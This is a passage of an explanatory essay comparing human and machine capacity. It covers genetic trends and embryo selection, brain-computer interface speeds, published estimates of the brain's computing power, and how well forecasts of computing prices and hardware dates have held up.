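Human genes are changing too, but far more slowly than test scores. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) reports polygenic scores for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants, and it accounted for 3.74% of the variation in how much education people completed. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade.

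People with higher scores had fewer children, mainly because they started later. For women, each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children and a first birth about seven months later. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to women aged 21 or younger and men aged 22 or younger, the link between the score and the number of children disappeared.

People with higher scores live longer, so the older Icelanders who survived to give samples had unusually high scores for their generation, which made the decline look steeper. To avoid this bias, Kong and colleagues measured the decline only among people born since 1940, and found 0.012 standard deviations per decade. They also calculated the expected decline from how many children people had and when they had them, which gave 0.010.

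In a smaller sample of 1,577 people with IQ scores, one standard deviation of the polygenic score corresponded to 3.8 IQ points. The measured decline in the polygenic score is therefore equivalent to 0.038 IQ points per decade. But the score captures only some of the genetic influence on education. If the full influence accounts for 30% of the variation in education, about eight times as much as the score does, and the missing variants affect fertility and IQ in the same way, the decline is 0.30 points per decade. This is a tenth of the Flynn effect, in the opposite direction, and at that rate average IQ would take 500 years to fall by one standard deviation.

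The Icelandic trend may not hold elsewhere. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* lists studies from Estonia, the Nordic countries and the United States in which education had opposite effects on how many children men and women had. In the Norwegian data, less able men had fewer children than other men.

### Gains from choosing embryos

Parents could also change the next generation's genes deliberately. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic can test several embryos, calculate a polygenic score for each and implant the one with the highest score. In 2014 the researchers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom judged that this method alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

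Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated the gain by simulation. They combined the genomes of 919 young Greek men in random pairs, generated virtual embryos for each pair and predicted their IQs with a score that explained 4.3% of the variation. The best of ten embryos was about three points above the average of its siblings. With five, the typical number in an IVF cycle, the gain was 2.5 points. Karavani and colleagues also derived an approximate formula:

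gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and n is the number of embryos. The gain rises in proportion to r but very slowly with n. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would multiply the gain by only 1.7.

Better scores would increase the gain, but estimates of the maximum differ. *Embryo selection*, on Gwern Branwen's website, gives a maximum of nine IQ points from ten embryos, assuming that common DNA variants explain 33% of the variation in IQ. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, on the blog The Infinitesimal, gives six points, using an estimate of 14% from comparisons of siblings. The sibling figure is more relevant because the embryos parents choose among are siblings.

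| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Score available in 2019 (Karavani and colleagues) | 4.3% | 3 points |
| Upper limit from siblings (*Science fictions*) | 14% | 6 points |
| Upper limit from common variants (*Embryo selection*) | 33% | 9 points |

Scores have already improved, and a newer commercial one explains about 16% of the variation in a short reasoning test among unrelated people and about 13% between siblings. That would bring the gain close to six points. However, the developers have not disclosed their algorithm, so outsiders cannot check the score itself.

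These are averages, and any one child could differ greatly. Karavani and colleagues considered a favourable case in which selection adds six points, and the score and the parents' own IQs together capture all the genetic influence. Even then, the child's IQ would have a 95% range of 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average. The Infinitesimal adds that one person's results on tests 30 days apart typically differ by eight points, which is more than the expected gain.

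The effect on the population would be even smaller. If a tenth of all children gained six points each, their generation's average would rise by 0.6 points, the same gain that the Flynn effect produced every two years. Even that would require a large change in medical practice. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that fertility clinics do not offer such screening as standard care and that professional societies consider it unready.

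A more ambitious proposal would remove most of the wait between generations. *Iterated embryo selection* describes a method, first set out by Shulman in 2009, in which scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make embryos for another round. Several rounds could take a fraction of the time a person needs to grow up, and in theory the method could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. The children from the final round would still need to grow up, so Hawking's 18-year delay would remain.

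### The speed of brain-computer interfaces

Connecting adult brains to computers would avoid that delay. By January 2026, 21 people had joined trials of brain implants made by Musk's company Neuralink, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The implants let people with paralysis control computers, phones and robotic limbs. Researchers compare such devices by their data rate in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An able-bodied person using a mouse typically reaches 8 to 10 bits per second.

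A paralysed man with a brain implant typed 22 words per minute by imagining that he was tapping keys (Blackwell, 2026). This was 81% of the average smartphone typing speed for able-bodied people his age. It is about two bits per second, assuming five characters per word and roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English text.

The highest measured rate comes from sheep. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) played tones to two sheep and used a neural network to identify each tone from activity in the auditory cortex. The average rates were 202 and 230 bits per second. They give rates of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the surface of the brain and about 1 for devices inside blood vessels. Paradromics, which makes the device, says in *Think Fast* that its rate is more than 20 times the one Neuralink first reported.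 But the experimenters chose the tones, so the test measured how well the device could read a brain, not how fast an animal or a person could produce decisions.

People may not be able to use such speeds. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people typing, moving, perceiving and remembering all process task-relevant information at about 10 bits per second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information, but not how hard it is pressed. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, according to Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, so the bottleneck lies between perception and action. An implant with more electrodes could record more brain activity without helping its user decide faster.

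Perkins and colleagues see other uses for spare capacity, such as reducing delays and errors and detecting a user's mood. These would make an interface better to use, and even 10 bits per second restores a great deal for a paralysed person. But none of the measured rates shows that an implant increases an able-bodied person's mental capacity.

### What a doubling of human capacity would change

Suppose that a future treatment doubled the capacity of every brain. In the crossing formula, the biological level B becomes 2B:

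log₂(2B/M) = log₂(B/M) + 1

Doubling human capacity widens the gap by one doubling, so it delays the crossing by one machine doubling time, however large the gap was before. If AI chips keep doubling their performance per dollar every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates, the delay is 1.7 years. If the machine curve instead tracks the computation used to train leading language models, the delay is 5.2 months.

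Smaller improvements delay the crossing by less. If machine capacity doubles every two years, a 6% increase in brain capacity delays the crossing by two months. To postpone it indefinitely, people would have to double their own capacity every two years, which is a 512-fold increase in each 18-year generation.

This calculation measures capacity as computing power, which may not reflect how useful a gain in intelligence is. People of very different abilities have brains of similar size, so a modest biological change might greatly increase what someone can do. If a machine needed ten times the computing power to match that increase, the delay would be 3.3 machine doublings instead of a fraction of one. There is no accepted way to convert IQ points into computing power, so it is unclear which figure is closer.

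### People and machines as one system

The comparison also assumes that people and machines are separate. Engineers use computers to design the next generation of computers, and most people do at least some of their thinking with a device at hand. In his reply to Hawking, Kurzweil described AI as a product of human intelligence and wrote that the "human-technology civilization" was taking the next step in evolution.

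The Nordic review cites researchers who attribute falling Norwegian arithmetic scores partly to people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. A conscript with a calculator can do sums that earlier conscripts could not, but he takes the test without one. Scores can therefore fall even as people accomplish more with their tools.

If human and machine capacities add together, the combined total always exceeds that of the machines alone, so those two curves never cross. The original crossing date stays the same but now marks when machines supply half of the combined capacity. Ten machine doublings later, the human share falls to about 0.1%. Kurzweil cited Moravec's view that a hybrid brain would ultimately be "99.999...% nonbiological". Machines would reach 99.999% of the total 16.6 doublings after the crossing, or 33 years at a two-year doubling time.

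Simply adding human and machine abilities together is a poor model for work in which a machine needs a person to direct it or check its results. A person who can make decisions at only 10 bits per second may then limit the pair, and faster machines will help less and less. If the machine can do the whole job alone, that limit disappears, and it makes more sense to compare the machine with an unaided person. Finding out which case applies to a particular job requires comparing the machine working alone with a person using the same machine.

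## Estimates of how much computing a brain does

Comparing computer hardware with an unaided person requires a brain-equivalent, which is enough computing power to do what one human brain does. Nobody can measure this directly. Some researchers scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Others count the brain's components and multiply by how much computing each one does. Published figures run from 10¹² to 10³⁰ operations per second.

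### Moravec's retina method

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is simpler than that of most brain tissue, and robot vision programs already did something similar. He calculated as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports edges or motion in one small patch of the image, which makes a million detections per image.
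2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least precise. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain is then at least 30,000 times as large, and his factor of 100,000 implies a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith found factors from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares volume, mass, neurons, synapses (the junctions between neurons) or energy use. Applying those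 factors to Moravec's figure for the retina gives a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

Moravec had raised his estimate twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10¹² per second. The computers available to AI researchers ran at 10⁶, and colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up an estimate for the retina by the number of neurons in the brain and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴.

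Neuron counts alone do not explain the middle figure. Moravec's 1998 article puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion. Scaling by that factor of 1,000 would have produced 10¹² again.

Moravec checked his final figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if it were only one thousandth, the same comparison would put the brain at 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

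Carlsmith's main objection is that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to changing light. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers and thinks the networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires.

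### Kurzweil's two figures

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Kurzweil gave separate figures for imitating the brain's functions and for simulating its parts. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the first at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The second is a product of four numbers:

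10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 10² transactions per second × 10³ calculations per transaction = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

The last term covers the nonlinear behaviour of each neuron and connection. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) attributes Kurzweil's preference for the lower figure to his view that modelling a whole brain region takes far less computation than the region's individual components would imply. By 2024 he had lowered the functional figure to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

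The term most open to challenge is the 100 transactions per second. Carlsmith thinks that neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and *More than MACs* (2025) uses a rate of 0.7. Replacing 100 with 0.7 lowers Kurzweil's detailed figure from 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10¹⁶. *More than MACs* also assumes up to ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil did. From the firing rate, the synapse count and the brain's power consumption of 20 watts, it derives an efficiency of 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain.

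### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating the requirement in his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. A process inside a cell affects performance only if it changes those signals, so the model can leave out or summarise much of the biology. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and the low firing rates he assumes, the brain's synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes (electrical pulses) per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks the computation for learning plausibly fits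 within that range too. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little, mostly because they are slower, less precise or less common.

The functional method is a general version of Moravec's. Scaling up from neural-network models of the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. His middle case assumes that fully human-level recognition takes 100 times as much computation and uses 1% of the visual cortex, and that this 1% is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This implies 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases widen the range to 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls his inputs for the share of cortex and the extra computation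 "very made-up".

Carlsmith's limit method uses physics to estimate a possible upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy. The brain's 20 watts are enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the same power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁹ using today's designs for multiplication circuits. The limit is not strict, because the brain need not work like computer arithmetic, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that matching the brain requires far less computing than the limit.

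The communication method estimates the brain's computing from how much information moves around it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a supercomputer can follow links through a network. Counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one link, it estimates 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the brain. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, so a typical supercomputer that matched the brain's communication would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Applying this range to the brain assumes that it has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100 chip, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

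Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. The true minimum could be lower, since the brain is only one example of a system that can do these tasks. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually inclined to favor low figures.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raises it to 10²⁴ FLOP per year, about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because the brain is highly efficient. It allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. The adjustment makes sense if the brain gets more out of each operation than software does, but low energy use alone would not justify it.

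*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶ and a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It treats the number as a convenient unit and does not assume that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per firing and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second reproduces this range. That firing rate is a neuron's maximum, set by the brief pause it needs after each spike. At an average rate of 0.7 firings per second, the same multiplication gives 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴. Computer makers also quote peak speeds, but a machine that imitates the brain only has to handle the spikes that occur. A second calculation in the paper, based on storage capacity, gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸.

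In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) consider the more demanding goal of emulation, which means reproducing the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that this would require between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of biological detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement "radically uncertain". They considered two models, one with very simple neurons and one that divides each neuron into five compartments and simulates ion flow through its membrane. They concluded that running a human brain would take a large cluster of chips, but no larger than those used for the largest AI systems. xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Neither model could form new memories, because both leave out long-term changes at synapses.

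### How much happens inside a neuron

Many of these estimates depend on counting spikes and synapses, which may miss much of what neurons do. Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, objects that brain simulations cover electrical signals and the sizes of connections, but real neurons also change which genes are active. Neurons may also do a lot of processing in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Carlsmith discusses a deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues built in 2020 to model one neuron. If every neuron needed a network like that, the whole brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. As with the retina, however, we can't infer much from one working network about how little computing another would need to do the same job.

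Estimates can also overstate how much computing a more detailed model needs. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) estimates that a fruit fly's brain needs 10⁹ FLOP/s at the level of the network, but 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which model the flow of ions. The second figure is the first multiplied by 1.2 million, the FLOP/s that one such neuron requires. But that requirement applies once per neuron, and an insect has roughly 100,000 neurons, so the total should be nearer 10¹¹. For 86 billion human neurons, the same model needs about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

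Counting components can badly overestimate what a system computes. The V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Assuming one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of 10¹⁴. Anyone who knows how the chip works can avoid this mistake, but nobody understands the brain that well. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter everything. The methods found interesting patterns but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processed information.

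With so little evidence, experts' answers depend heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some assume that simple models are good enough until shown otherwise, while others assume that all the biological detail matters until someone shows that a model can do without it. A complete simulation of a simple animal would help to settle this. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, Carlsmith found no model that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, though by 2025 models could reproduce specific behaviours. The main obstacles are that researchers lack data on how the worm's neurons behave and do not know which biological details matter. They already have enough computing power, since Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one modern graphics chip could run the simulation.

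### Whether FLOP/s can measure a brain

FLOP/s may be the wrong unit, because a brain does not work by adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Moravec instead rated brains by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate them, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He noted that a person imitating a computer carries out less than one instruction per second.

*Brain limits*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, considers two other units, synapse operations and the total distance that nerve impulses travel each second. Distance matters because moving signals is a major limit on both brains and chips. Neither unit converts to FLOP/s at a fixed rate. Shiller (2026) makes a similar point in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* about AI systems that seem to have minds. Counting their basic operations avoids having to decide what qualifies as one individual, but we still need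 to know what the totals mean.

Kurzweil answers the objection that brains are analogue by saying that digital computers can simulate analogue processes to any desired accuracy, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces his answer. If he is right, some number of FLOP/s must be enough to simulate a brain. But greater accuracy takes more operations, so his answer does not show how large that number is.

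Carlsmith's question of how much computing would be enough does not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP. This answers the objection well, but it also means that his 10¹⁵ does not measure the computing that brain tissue does. The two can differ enormously. The roadmap's upper figure of 10³⁰ FLOP/s is more than 100 million times what an ideal computer doing ordinary arithmetic could do on the brain's 20 watts. A figure that high reflects the computing needed to simulate the brain's physical processes in fine detail. A program that only had to do the same tasks could probably ignore most of that detail.

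### Memory and communication

A computer with enough FLOP/s may still lack the memory to hold as much information as a brain, or the connections to move it around fast enough. Moravec believed that the requirements for speed and memory went together. He estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS and, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, 100 million megabytes of memory. Computers had long had about the same ratio, one megabyte of memory per MIPS.

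Moravec's ratio of memory to processing power no longer holds. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, a current American supercomputer that has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan has about 0.003 bytes for each FLOP/s, roughly 1/300 of Moravec's ratio.

Its 5.4 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes) would still hold a basic description of a brain. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that the strengths of 10¹⁵ synapses would take about one petabyte. More detailed models need more memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the ten petabytes he needed to store the synapses in one brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

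Moving the data is harder than storing it. Peak arithmetic speed has doubled every 1.3 years, memory bandwidth every 2.9 years and the bandwidth between chips every 4.1 years. Simulations typically update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates per second, at least 10,000 times the number of spikes the synapses receive.

Programs can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation by several orders of magnitude, although the savings are smaller in densely connected networks with a lot of activity, and little simulation software supports the technique yet. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and communication, so he warns that his estimates can't be used to determine whether any particular computer could match a person.

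### The spread a crossing date has to carry

The estimates cover different tasks and levels of detail, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also share some sources, so their agreement around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ is weaker evidence than it looks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, final figure | Imitating function | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Imitating function | 10¹⁶ |
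| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulating neurons and connections | 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | Modelling signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| *More than MACs* | Synaptic operations | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| *GATE* | Automating the hardest tasks | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Reference unit | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Neurons at maximum firing rate, or storage capacity | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |
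| 2008 roadmap | Emulation at different levels of detail | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ |

A forecast about imitating the brain's functions should allow for at least the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The estimates from 2025 and 2026 span almost five orders of magnitude, from 7 × 10¹³ to 6.2 × 10¹⁸. Computing per dollar would have to double 16.4 times to cover that span, which would take 28 years at one doubling every 1.7 years. Carlsmith also allows a small chance that the requirement is higher still, above 10²¹. Estimates for emulation span 15 orders of magnitude, or 50 doublings, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that copying a whole brain down to its atoms will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

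## The falling price of computing and the date of a brain-equivalent machine

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster also needs a record of computing prices. Moravec and Kurzweil each plotted how much computing $1,000 bought over the twentieth century and extended the curve until it reached their estimate for the brain. Moravec chose the price of a personal computer because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected supercomputers to match the brain within about a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person can do.

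### A century of computing prices

Moravec's chart covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. By 1940, mechanical calculators were a thousand times as fast as calculation by hand. Computing per dollar then rose a millionfold by 1980. That works out to a doubling every four years before 1940 and every two years from 1940 to 1980. Moravec saw hints in the chart that the doubling time, which had fallen to a year by the late 1990s, would shrink further.

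Kurzweil plotted 49 machines and found the same acceleration. According to his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), it took 90 years to produce the first $1,000 computer that ran at 1 MIPS. By the time of the article, $1,000 computers were gaining another MIPS every day. Moravec also gives 1990 as the year when 1 MIPS cost $1,000.

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected critics to object that chips could not keep shrinking. Moravec recalled that engineers had warned of this in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, and that progress had then sped up. Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would end around 2019 but expected new designs, such as chips with thousands of layers, to take over. Bostrom noted that people used the name "Moore's law" for several different claims. He proposed restating it as exponential growth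 in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, however engineers achieve it.

Computing performance per dollar has continued to grow, but its doubling time did not keep shrinking. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Developers train most large AI models on these parallel chips. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The GPUs that AI researchers commonly used improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but this may only be because laboratories started buying better cards.

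Such studies disagree partly because they measure computing in different units. *Trends in GPU price performance* cites a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that computing per dollar doubled every 1.7 years in MIPS but every 2.3 years in FLOP/s. For AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, which also means a doubling about every 1.7 years. All these rates are slower than the one-year doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil reported for the end of the twentieth century.

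### Kurzweil's fitted formula

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. For 1900, the inner power is 3.4⁰, or 1, so S is 10^(6 − 11), or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, the inner power is 3.4, which gives 10^(20.40 − 11), or 2.5 billion calculations per second. The calculation for 2023 has four steps:

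1. The year term is (2023 − 1900)/100 = 1.23.
2. 3.4^1.23 = 4.505.
3. 6.00 × 4.505 = 27.03.
4. 27.03 − 11.00 = 16.03, so S is about 1.1 × 10¹⁶.

This matches Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10¹⁶ for one human brain. Three years later, the formula gives ten brains for the same money.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
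| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 months |

The growth rate itself grows exponentially, by a factor of 3.4 each century, so the forecast depends on the acceleration continuing.

The formula's estimates were too high even for years that had already passed. For 1990 it gives 11 million calculations per second, 11 times the 1 MIPS that Moravec and Kurzweil's own article report. In 2004, Moravec described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that reached just over 10¹³ operations per second for about $6 million, a record low price for a machine of that power. That is 1.7 × 10⁹ per $1,000, a sixteenth of the 2.6 × 10¹⁰ that the formula gives for that year. Neither comparison is exact, because a calculation, an instruction and a benchmark operation are different units.

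The formula is also inconsistent with the rest of Kurzweil's book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that the main text predicts $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, whereas the formula gives 2026.

### What $1,000 buys in late 2026

Comparing chips fairly requires stating the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. AI developers have moved to shorter formats because training does not need much precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the standard 32-bit format and warns that AI training usually runs faster than its chart suggests. Epoch AI instead multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself count as progress.

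By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² of these bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 9 × 10¹³ on 16-bit numbers. Google's TPU v6e chip offered about 2.6 times as much per dollar, but only at the price Google paid its manufacturing partners. All these figures are peak speeds, and the prices leave out the rest of the computer.

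Epoch AI's series ends there, but another year of growth at its average rate of 49% would bring the total for $1,000 in late 2026 to 2.6 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. Kurzweil's formula is about 400 times too high at 8 bits and 850 times too high at 16 bits. Inflation explains little of the gap, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth less than $2,000 is today.

The slower doubling time accounts for most of the shortfall. The formula requires 21 doublings between 2005 and 2026, a factor of more than two million. One doubling every 2.46 years would produce only eight or nine, a factor of about 370. At 8 bits, the computing power that $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 was 5.8 doublings short of 10¹⁶. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy that much around 2035, and Epoch AI's confidence interval gives a range of 2034 to 2039.

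Those dates may be too early, because the price of consumer graphics cards rose sharply in 2026. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported in October that the RTX 5080 had doubled from its launch price of $999. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. A rise of that size cuts performance per dollar by 26%, which cancels about nine months of progress at a 1.7-year doubling time. By the end of November, the top gaming card, the RTX 5090, cost $6,500, according to TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026). Data-centre chip prices may have moved differently, but Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting what ordinary buyers would have at home.

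### Which hardware dates held

Alan Turing made the earliest forecast in the table below. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation at least 30% of the time. He specified memory instead of speed, and he thought the main problem would be programming.

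| Forecast | Hardware | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits of storage | About 2000 | Supercomputers had more by 1990, but no program passed the test in 2000 |
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² operations per second for a few billion dollars | About 1984 | Nobody funded the project |
| Moravec, 1978 | A million times the power of a PDP-10 computer for $1 million | About 1988 | Missed by a factor of about 1,000 |
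| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² in a supercomputer | Late 1990s | Held: 1.5 × 10¹² in 1997 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Held: AI chips exceeded this by 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | Held at 8 bits in early 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Held: 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Held: IBM's Summit passed it in 2018 |
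| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2023 | Missed: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits by the end of 2025 |

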